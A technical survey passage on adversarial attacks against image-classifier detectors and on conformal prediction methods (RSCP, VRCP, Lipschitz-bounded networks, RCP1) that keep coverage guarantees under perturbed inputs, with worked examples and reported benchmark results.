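Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) showed the same pattern in *Are Odds Really Odd?* with a detector that adds random noise to an image. If the image comes from a standard attack, the noise tends to push the network's output back towards the true class, and the detector looks for this shift. On CIFAR-10, it reportedly caught 99% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%. Its designers had suggested how an attacker who knew about the detector might respond, but it still caught 49% to 88% of those attacks at a false alarm rate of 5%, depending on the amount of noise.

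Hosseini and colleagues instead made the network's outputs for altered images resemble its usual outputs for ordinary images, both with and without noise. The detection rate fell to 2.2% or less, below the 5% false alarm rate for ordinary images.

A new detector trained on these attacks caught 62.7% of them, but only 1.7% of attacks designed to evade it. After several rounds in which each side adapted to the other, the final detector caught 2.9%. Hosseini and colleagues explain that such detectors rely on properties the classifier doesn't need to classify well, so an attacker can imitate those properties and still get the wrong label.

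Tramèr and co-authors completely broke more published detectors in a 2020 re-evaluation. It is therefore unwise to trust a detector just because its designers couldn't break it, although these results don't prove that every detector must fail.

### Robust detection and robust classification

A detector can reject an altered image without knowing what it originally showed. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that this makes detection only slightly easier than classification if computing time doesn't matter.

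The theorem treats the classifier and detector as one system that either labels an input or rejects it. The system is robust on an ordinary input x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered input within ε of x, either rejects it or labels it correctly. A system that rejects everything is not robust, because it must label x itself correctly.

If a system is robust at distance ε on 90% of ordinary inputs, someone can use it to build a classifier that never rejects and, for at least 90% of ordinary inputs, correctly labels every altered version within ε/2. The same holds for any percentage and any distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality.

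The new classifier handles an altered input x̂ in two steps:

1. Run the original system on x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and return the label of that input.

To see why this works, suppose the system is robust on x and x̂ is within ε/2 of x. The search in step 2 always finds an input, because the system accepts x and x is within ε/2 of x̂. Any input the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, and so within ε of x. The system gives the right label to every input it accepts within ε of x, so the returned label is right. A label returned in step 1 is right for the same reason.

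A similar construction works in reverse, turning a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects any input that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2, so it may also reject ordinary inputs that lie close to a boundary between classes.

Step 2 requires finding an accepted input in the surrounding region or establishing that there is none. For a deep network, this is generally an intractable optimisation problem. The theorem therefore doesn't provide a practical classifier, and a practical robust detector may still be easier to build than a practical robust classifier.

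Tramèr uses the theorem to check published claims. If a detector is robust on 90% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 per pixel, then there is a slow classifier that is robust on 90% at 4/255. The best classifier known at the time reached about 79% at 4/255 without extra training data. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known one, though none of their designers had claimed such a breakthrough.

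This check assumes that slow classifiers are about as hard to make robust as fast ones. Tramèr argues that nobody has found a way to turn extra computation into robustness, and that research suggests the main limit is the amount of training data, which the construction doesn't increase. If someone did find a way, showing that a detector implies an implausibly robust classifier would be weaker evidence against the detector. The theorem agrees well with results for provably robust defences. One such detector had an error rate within three percentage points of the rate the construction gives when applied to the best comparable classifier.

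The theorem also applies to conformal detectors, whatever score they use. A detector that flags 5% of ordinary images can be robust on at most 95% of them, and its claimed robustness at ε should be compared with that of the best classifiers at ε/2.

### A detector with a 77% false alarm rate

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested detectors on images that are the reverse of the usual adversarial example. These images have large, visible changes, but the network still gives them their original, correct label. A detector should flag them because the network is confident about pictures that people can no longer recognise. In a pilot study, five people recognised about 9% of heavily altered CIFAR-10 images, while the network labelled every image correctly.

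Borji set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of held-out ordinary images. A detector using the largest softmax probability caught none of the altered images, while one using the Mahalanobis distance to the class averages caught all of them. Borji then changed the attack so that it also kept this distance small. Detection fell from 100% to 0%, the network kept its label on every image, and the pixel changes were as large as before. A second detector fitted to different data also caught none, so the attacker didn't need the detector's exact parameters.

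Putting too much weight on the feature distance limited the attacker's gains, because the network then kept its label on only 11% of images. But with a wide range of smaller weights, the attack evaded the detector with almost no drawback. The same evasion worked on an adversarially trained network.

One detector measured the spread of features separately for each class. With a threshold from held-out images, it caught 95% of the images from the original attack and none from the adaptive one, with a false alarm rate of about 4%. An earlier test had it flagging 100% of the adaptive images at every weight, but the threshold in that test came from the same images used to fit the detector, and it also flagged 77% of held-out ordinary images.

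Split conformal calibration would have prevented this mistake but would not have made the detector robust. The correctly calibrated detectors here were in effect label-free conformal alarms, and they missed every adaptive attack while keeping false alarms near 5%.

Borji's results show that an attacker can bring a feature distance back to normal even while changing an image beyond recognition. They don't directly measure how well these detectors handle small changes that cause wrong labels. The Mahalanobis detector caught 98% of standard attacks of that kind, but Borji reports no adaptive version of them.

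### A test protocol

The following protocol avoids the main faults in these evaluations.

1. Fix the perturbation budget and its norm before running the attack. Show some of the altered inputs to people and choose a budget at which they still give the original label, so that nobody can dismiss a successful attack because the image changed meaning. For malware, check that the altered program still does harm. Then repeat the attack with much larger budgets. If accuracy stays high even when the attacker can change the whole input, the attack is probably faulty.

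2. Set the threshold on ordinary inputs that played no part in training the classifier, fitting the detector or choosing the score. Measure the false alarm rate on a further set of ordinary inputs.

3. State the false alarm rate next to every detection rate. AUROC can't replace a detection rate at a threshold someone would use.

4. Attack the classifier and detector together, using an attack designed for the detector's score. Count it as a success only if the system accepts the altered input with a wrong label. Try several attacks and, for each input, keep the one that works best. If the detector uses counts, random noise or other steps that hide the gradient, include an attack that approximates them. Publish the code so that others can try to do better.

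5. Report accuracy on ordinary inputs after rejection, counting each rejected one as an error. Then report the share of ordinary inputs on which the system is robust in Tramèr's sense. Compare this share with that of an adversarially trained classifier at the same budget, and with the best known classifiers at half the budget.

The published figures for DkNN on MNIST allow a rough version of this report. At a credibility threshold of 0.1, DkNN accepted and correctly labelled about 91% of ordinary images. Sitawarin and Wagner's attack, which could change each pixel by up to 0.2, got a wrong answer accepted on roughly 23%. DkNN therefore handled between 68% and 77% of images correctly both before and during the attack, depending on how many of the successfully attacked images were among the 91%. An attack that also tried to raise credibility would probably lower that share.

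## Keeping coverage when inputs are attacked

An attacker who knows a detector can usually evade it. A different approach lets altered inputs through and tries to keep the true label in the prediction set anyway. Let x be an ordinary input with true label y, and let ε be the perturbation budget. A predictor has robust coverage if

 P(the set for x′ contains y, for every x′ within ε of x) ≥ 1 − α

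With ε = 0, this is the ordinary coverage guarantee. Unlike in the poisoning attacks described earlier, the attacker alters only the new input and leaves the calibration data clean.

### How much coverage an attack removes

Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, calibrated a predictor on ordinary CIFAR-10 images with a target coverage of 90%. Coverage met the target on ordinary test images but fell to about 30% on attacked ones. The attack usually raised the true label's score above the threshold set on ordinary images, which excluded that label from the prediction set.

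Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, found the opposite problem. They attacked ordinary networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with perturbations of a standard size for adversarial research, such as 8/255 per pixel. All three conformal methods they tested kept good coverage, but the prediction sets contained nearly all of the 10 or 100 classes. On unattacked images, the sets averaged 1.03 labels for CIFAR-10 and 2.39 for CIFAR-100.

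The most likely reason for the difference is that Liu and colleagues calibrated on attacked images. If an attack gives a wrong class a softmax probability of 0.999 on almost every image, the true label has a probability of at most 0.001, so its score, one minus that probability, is at least 0.999. Calibrating on attacked images then raises the threshold to about that level, and the prediction sets become useless because they include almost every label. Calibrating on ordinary images keeps the threshold low, so the set probably contains only the attacker's label and misses the true one.

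### Raising the threshold

Most methods for robust coverage rely on one short argument. Let q be the threshold from ordinary calibration, and suppose that no change within ε can raise the score of the true label by more than b:

 s(x′, y) ≤ s(x, y) + b for every x′ within ε of x

The original input x is exchangeable with the calibration examples, so s(x, y) ≤ q with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever that holds, s(x′, y) ≤ q + b, so a set containing every label whose score at x′ is at most q + b includes the true label with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the attacker does within the budget.

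The coverage guarantee applies even if the attacker knows the classifier, the calibration data and the threshold, because the inequality holds for every x′. But the original input must still be drawn in the same way as the calibration data. The guarantee fails if an attacker searches thousands of photographs for one that the predictor already gets wrong and submits it unaltered.

For example, a score with a Lipschitz constant of 1 changes by at most the size of the change to the input. If ε = 0.1, then b is also 0.1, so a threshold of 0.6 becomes 0.7. The table shows a cat photo before and after an attack, with one minus softmax as the score.

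| Label | Score before the attack | Score after the attack | In the set after the attack, threshold 0.6 | In the set after the attack, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.58 | 0.68 | no | yes |
| Dog | 0.64 | 0.55 | yes | yes |
| Fox | 0.81 | 0.80 | no | no |
| Horse | 0.97 | 0.97 | no | no |

The ordinary set changes from {cat} to {dog}, while the set with the raised threshold is {cat, dog} both before and after the attack. Raising the threshold also adds labels with scores between 0.6 and 0.7 to the sets of unaltered images, so coverage on those images rises above 90%. With ε = 0.4, the threshold would reach 1 and every set would contain every label.

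Robust coverage therefore depends on finding a small b that is guaranteed to be large enough. For an ordinary deep network, nobody knows the smallest valid b, and a crude bound is usually so large that the prediction set includes every label.

### Averaging over random noise

Gendler and colleagues obtained b by changing the score. Their method, randomly smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP), adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages the scores:

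 s̃(x, y) = Φ⁻¹(average of s(x + v, y) over random noise v)

The noise v has standard deviation σ in every pixel value. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a number between 0 and 1 to a position on the standard bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. When two images are close together, their noisy copies largely overlap, so the averages can't differ much. An established theorem shows that a change with an ℓ2 norm of at most ε moves s̃ by at most ε/σ, for any network and any score between 0 and 1, so b = ε/σ.

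Suppose σ is twice ε, so b = 0.5, and the calibration threshold is an average score of 0.60. This is 0.25 on the bell-curve scale. Adding 0.5 gives 0.75, which converts back to an average score of 0.77. More noise lowers b but also makes the images harder to classify. Gendler and colleagues found that the prediction sets are often large unless the network already classifies noisy images well.

On the attacked CIFAR-10 images, RSCP restored coverage to the target with slightly larger sets. But its guarantee had a gap, because the theorem concerns the exact average over all possible noise, while the software estimates this average from a limited number of noisy copies. Gendler and colleagues treated the estimate as exact and left a bound on its error to future work.

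Yan and co-authors later closed the gap with a corrected method called RSCP+. As Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, explain, it calibrates at a slightly stricter level and adds an allowance for sampling error to the threshold:

 allowance = √(ln(1/β) / (2 × number of noisy copies))

Here β is the probability that the allowance is too small. With β = 0.001 and 1,024 copies, the allowance is 0.058. Halving it would take four times as many copies. In the example, the allowance raises the threshold from 0.60 to 0.66 before the step of 0.5 on the bell-curve scale, and from 0.77 to 0.82 after it. The method also lowers the new image's scores by a separate allowance.

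If the calibration threshold is above 0.942, adding 0.058 takes it past 1 and every label enters the prediction set. Thresholds this high are common when there are many classes. For example, when the score is one minus softmax, a set can contain 39 labels only if the threshold is at least 1 − 1/39, or about 0.974.

### Checking every nearby input

Jeary and colleagues developed two versions of a method, VRCP, that replaces noise with a network verifier. The verifier is a program that computes the highest and lowest values each network output can take when the input changes by up to ε. Exact verifiers are very slow. Faster ones return ranges that are valid but wider than necessary, so the coverage guarantee still holds but the prediction sets are larger.

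VRCP-I runs the verifier on each new input and keeps a label if its lowest possible score within ε of that input is at most q. For the altered cat photograph, the verifier might find that the probability of "cat" could be as high as 0.42 within ε. The lowest possible score is then 0.58, and "cat" stays in the set. The guarantee holds because the original image is within ε of the altered one, so the lowest possible score can't exceed the original image's score.

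VRCP-C runs the verifier during calibration instead. It replaces each calibration example's score with the highest score an attacker could give its true label, and sets the threshold from these worst-case scores. Coverage holds because the new input's worst-case score is exchangeable with them, and no attack within the budget can raise the true label's score above that worst case. New inputs need no verification, but changing the attack budget requires recalibrating.

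Jeary and colleagues compared these methods using the same ℓ2 budget for each method, 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet (200 classes). Target coverage was 90%. The table shows actual coverage and average set size on images attacked with PGD. PTT extends RSCP+ by using 500 more held-out images to reshape the scores.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
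| Ordinary conformal prediction | 87.8%, 1.7 labels | 89.0%, 6.7 labels | 88.6%, 38.2 labels |
| RSCP+ | 100%, 10 labels | 100%, 100 labels | 100%, 200 labels |
| RSCP+ with PTT | 98.3%, 8.4 labels | 92.5%, 26.4 labels | 93.1%, 90.6 labels |
| VRCP-I | 98.6%, 4.5 labels | 97.1%, 22.5 labels | 95.8%, 72.5 labels |
| VRCP-C | 99.5%, 5.0 labels | 98.3%, 23.7 labels | 96.5%, 77.8 labels |

RSCP+ always returned every label. With PTT, it sometimes gave useful sets and sometimes returned every label, depending on which images were used to reshape the scores. VRCP gave the smallest robust sets on all three datasets, with little variation.

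However, the ordinary predictor lost only 1 to 2.2 percentage points of coverage under these attacks. VRCP-I recovered this loss with prediction sets two to three times as large, and overshot the coverage target by 6 to 9 points. Part of the overshoot comes from the wide ranges that a fast verifier produces. Another part may arise because the guarantee has to allow for the worst possible change to the input, which PGD doesn't necessarily find.

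The comparison also puts smoothing at a disadvantage. Jeary and colleagues used networks trained without noisy images and set σ to twice the budget, so b is 0.5 however small the budget is. With a larger σ and a network trained for it, b would be smaller.

Verification took about 0.5 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 7.2 seconds on the larger CIFAR-100 network, compared with 0.09 seconds for the smoothed scores. VRCP-C therefore takes about nine hours to calibrate on 4,500 CIFAR-100 images but adds no verification time afterwards, while VRCP-I takes 7.2 seconds to verify each new image. On TinyImageNet, a faster and less precise verifier took 0.2 seconds. Jeary and colleagues acknowledge that on large networks exact verifiers become infeasible and fast ones give ranges too wide to be useful.

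VRCP has the advantage of not being limited to the ℓ2 norm. On CIFAR-10, when an attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.001, VRCP-I had 94.7% coverage with sets averaging 2.3 labels, compared with 87.2% and 1.7 labels for the ordinary predictor.

### Networks that can't change quickly

A third approach builds the limit into the network. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, used networks whose layers are constrained so that no output can change by more than the ℓ2 size of the change to the input. They turn the output f(x)_y for label y into a score with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1:

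 s(x, y) = 1 − sigmoid((f(x)_y − c) / T)

The user chooses the constants c and T. The steepest slope of this score is 1/(4T), so b = ε/(4T). With T = 0.25, b equals ε, as in the cat example. The user adds b to the threshold once, and each new input then takes the same amount of computation as in ordinary conformal prediction.

On ImageNet, with ε = 0.02 and a coverage target of 90%, this method gave sets of 111 labels on average with 97.4% coverage, and took 0.012 seconds per image. CAS, the smoothing method from *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, returned all 1,000 labels and took 7.9 seconds. The two methods ran on different networks, and CAS used only 1,024 noisy copies per image, about a tenth of what it needs for reasonably small sets. The difference in speed is therefore more informative than the difference in set size. A set of 111 labels is too long for most uses.

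The method requires a network with a known, small Lipschitz constant. The available bounds for ordinary networks are very loose, and networks based on attention, such as vision transformers, generally have no such constant. The guarantee in this work also covers only ℓ2 changes.

Massena and colleagues also show how people who prefer small sets can keep the ordinary threshold q and use b to calculate how far coverage could fall. If the true label of an unattacked image scores at most q − b, no attack within the budget can push that label out of the set. The share of unattacked images that meet this condition is therefore a lower limit on coverage under attack.

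Gendler and colleagues had already proposed estimating this share from the calibration scores. Massena and colleagues found a mistake in the proof. The calibration data determine both the threshold and the estimate, so the estimate varies with the data and can be too high. Massena and colleagues instead estimate the share on a separate evaluation set and subtract a margin for sampling error. For example, if 82% of 5,000 evaluation images score at most q − b, then coverage under attack is at least about 79%, with 99.99% confidence. The margin is large enough for the limits at all budgets to hold at once.

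### One noisy copy per input

The cost of smoothing comes from estimating an average for every input. In *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025), the method RCP1 avoids the estimate by bounding the coverage of the whole procedure instead of the score of each input:

1. Add noise to each calibration image once, and compute the scores of the noisy images.
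2. Calibrate at a stricter level, α′.
3. Add noise to the new image once, and form the prediction set as usual.

For a given image, the true label enters the set with some probability that depends on the noise. If this probability is p before an attack, then after an attack within an ℓ2 budget of ε it is at least

 Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ)

Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, a probability of 0.90 can fall to 0.78. Different images have different values of p, and only their average is known to be at least 1 − α′. But the formula is convex in p, so the average of the bounds is never less than the bound at the average p. If p is 1 for half the images and 0.8 for the rest, the average after the attack is at least 0.82, which is above 0.78. To guarantee 90% coverage under attack, the user therefore needs ordinary coverage of about 96.3%, or α′ = 0.037.

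RCP1's prediction sets were about as large as those BinCP, a more efficient successor to CAS, produced with 64 to 128 noisy copies per image. For 5,000 ImageNet images and a large network, RCP1 took under three minutes, while BinCP with 128 copies would have taken almost six hours. Zargarbashi and colleagues don't expect RCP1 to outperform BinCP if computing time is unlimited.

RCP1's guarantee is weaker than the others because it averages over the noise. In VRCP-I, if the ordinary set for the original image contains the true label, the robust set for every altered version contains it too. VRCP-C protects every image for which the true label's worst-case score within ε is at most the threshold. In RCP1, an altered image's set includes the true label only with some probability, and the same image can get different sets on different runs. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that an attacker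 can break the coverage if the noise is fixed, so the software must draw fresh noise after the attacker submits the image. An attacker can also submit the same altered image repeatedly. If each set has a 10% chance of leaving out the true label, ten submissions give a 65% chance of at least one set without it.

### How small the budgets are

The ℓ2 budget of 0.03 in the CIFAR-10 comparison is tiny. Each image has 3,072 colour values, each stored as one of 256 levels. An attacker who edits an ordinary image file could change at most 58 of these values, by one level each. The budget of 0.001 per pixel value is smaller than a single level, so under that budget the attacker could not change any value.

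Liu and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier work. Gendler and colleagues used a budget of 0.125 on CIFAR images, while research on adversarial defences commonly uses 0.5. The other common budget, 8/255 per pixel value, allows changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74, 58 times 0.03.

Noise-based methods can handle somewhat larger changes. Zargarbashi and colleagues give results for RCP1 at a budget of 0.25, about ten times the budgets they note for VRCP and Lipschitz-bounded networks. They also report that RCP1 gives smaller prediction sets than either method at those smaller budgets. But part of this advantage probably comes from testing on a vision transformer, a type of network poorly suited to the other two methods.

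Average set size can also mislead. A predictor that returns one label for half the images and all 1,000 for the rest has an average set size of about 500, yet it may be more useful than one that always returns 100 labels. So Zargarbashi and colleagues also report the share of sets with only a few labels, and check the coverage of those sets separately.

### Weaker aims with smaller sets

Guaranteeing coverage for every possible change to an input is demanding, so some methods offer a weaker guarantee. Ghosh and co-authors (2023) proposed probabilistic robustness, which assumes that changes come from a known random distribution and requires coverage for only a chosen share of them. According to Massena and colleagues, the method takes a high quantile of each example's scores under random changes, then a quantile of these values across examples. This suits sensor noise or compression but not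 attacks, because an attacker will search for one of the few changes that the guarantee leaves out.

The developer can also attack the calibration images. If the developer uses the attacker's method and strength, attacked calibration images and attacked new images are exchangeable, and the ordinary guarantee applies. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) studies what happens when the strengths differ. A stronger attack during calibration raises the threshold and therefore the coverage, so coverage tends to be above the target if the real attack is weaker than the calibration attack, and below it if the real attack is stronger.

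Since nobody knows how strong a future attack will be, one suggestion is to accept a range of coverage, such as 87% to 93% for a target of 90%. An approximation for small attacks gives the interval of attack strengths for which coverage stays in this range. Calibrating with a stronger attack moves the interval upwards without changing its width, which depends on the accepted range and on how sensitive the network is.

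The experiments treated coverage of 88% to 92% as acceptable and calibrated with attacks of 8/255 or 16/255 per pixel value. As predicted, coverage stayed in this range over an interval of attack strengths, but the interval was wider at the higher calibration strength, which the approximation doesn't explain. The experiments used only FGSM, a single-step attack, so they don't establish how coverage would hold up against a stronger attack method.

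Better training can make the sets smaller. Liu and colleagues repeated their test on networks trained adversarially with the standard method (AT) and two later variants, TRADES and MART. They used AutoAttack, a strong combination of several attacks, which could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Coverage was between 92% and 95% in every case. The table gives the average set size and the accuracy of the network's top label under attack.

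| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 (objects) | CUB-200 (birds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 2.5 labels, 48% | 14.3 labels, 25% | 23.7 labels, 43% | 17.8 labels, 23% |
| TRADES | 2.5 labels, 51% | 12.2 labels, 26% | 22.8 labels, 44% | 22.3 labels, 22% |
| MART | 3.1 labels, 49% | 15.3 labels, 27% | 28.9 labels, 45% | 25.0 labels, 24% |

Adversarial training reduced the prediction sets on attacked CIFAR-10 images from nearly 10 labels to about 2.5, at a budget far larger than those in the VRCP comparison. But coverage was measured under only one attack, and the result has no bound b. The networks were also less accurate on ordinary images, with AT correct on 90% for CIFAR-10 and 69% for CIFAR-100.

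Liu and colleagues conclude that the two newer variants, MART and TRADES, often make the sets larger even when they improve accuracy. This is true of MART on all four datasets. TRADES gave larger sets than AT only on the bird dataset, where its accuracy was also lower. Liu and colleagues' own training method penalises networks for spreading probability over many classes, and they report that it produces substantially smaller sets.

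### Robust sets as a warning

An empty robust prediction set can't serve as an alarm for attacks. Robust coverage means that the set for an attacked input contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, so it is empty with probability at most α. If the guarantee holds at α = 0.05, an alarm that flags empty sets catches at most 5% of attacks within the budget.

A large set is a sign that the classifier is uncertain or fragile, but an unaltered photograph near the boundary between two classes can get the same set as an attacked one. When b is the same for every input, as with Lipschitz-bounded networks, the set doesn't measure fragility separately from uncertainty, because raising the threshold from q to q + b gives the same set as ordinary calibration at some smaller α.

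VRCP-I is more informative because it takes into account the inputs around each input. Its set contains every label that appears in the ordinary set of any input within ε. If the VRCP-I set is {dog}, no input within ε has any other label in its ordinary set. If the ordinary set is {dog} and the VRCP-I set is {dog, cat}, a small change might have removed "cat" from the ordinary set, although VRCP-I could also have included "cat" because the verifier's range is wide.

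A system can use robust sets to accept an answer only when the set has exactly one label, and send all other inputs to a person. If an accepted answer is wrong, the true label is missing from the set, which happens for at most a share α of inputs, even under the best attack within the budget. The detectors in the previous section had no such limit on successful attacks.

The limit is on the error rate across all inputs, so the error rate among accepted inputs can be higher. With α = 0.1, if only 20% of inputs get a single label, up to half of the accepted answers could be wrong. A smaller α lowers the limit but makes the sets larger and sends more ordinary inputs to a person. With RCP1, the limit holds only on average over the noise.

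Attackers can also exploit this rule by making the sets too large to use. Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, designed an attack for this purpose, called OPSA. It searches within the budget for a change that maximises

 sum over all labels k of sigmoid((f(x′)_k − f(x′)_y) / T)

When T is small, this is close to the number of labels the network ranks above the true one. The attacker doesn't need to know the significance level. In tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and mini-ImageNet, Bao and colleagues report that OPSA produced larger sets than existing attacks. They also trained networks on images altered by OPSA, using one part of the training data to set the threshold and the other to shrink the sets. They report that this made the networks more robust to OPSA and other attacks, but it provides no bound for attacks they didn't test.

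The choice of score can limit how large a set an attack can produce. With one minus softmax as the score and a threshold of 0.6, every label in the set has a probability of at least 0.4, so no attack can produce a set of more than two labels. The maximum is three at the raised threshold of 0.7 and 100 at 0.99, so this protection is weak when a poor classifier or a large budget pushes the threshold up. Two labels may also be enough for an attacker who wants to overload the reviewers, since the rule already sends every input with a two-label set to a person.

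Each of these guarantees holds only within its stated budget and norm. In preliminary trials on CIFAR-100, Qian and Xing attacked RSCP with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, and its coverage fell below the target. This doesn't contradict RSCP's guarantee, which covers only small ℓ2 changes. Beyond the budget, a robust set may again contain only the attacker's label.
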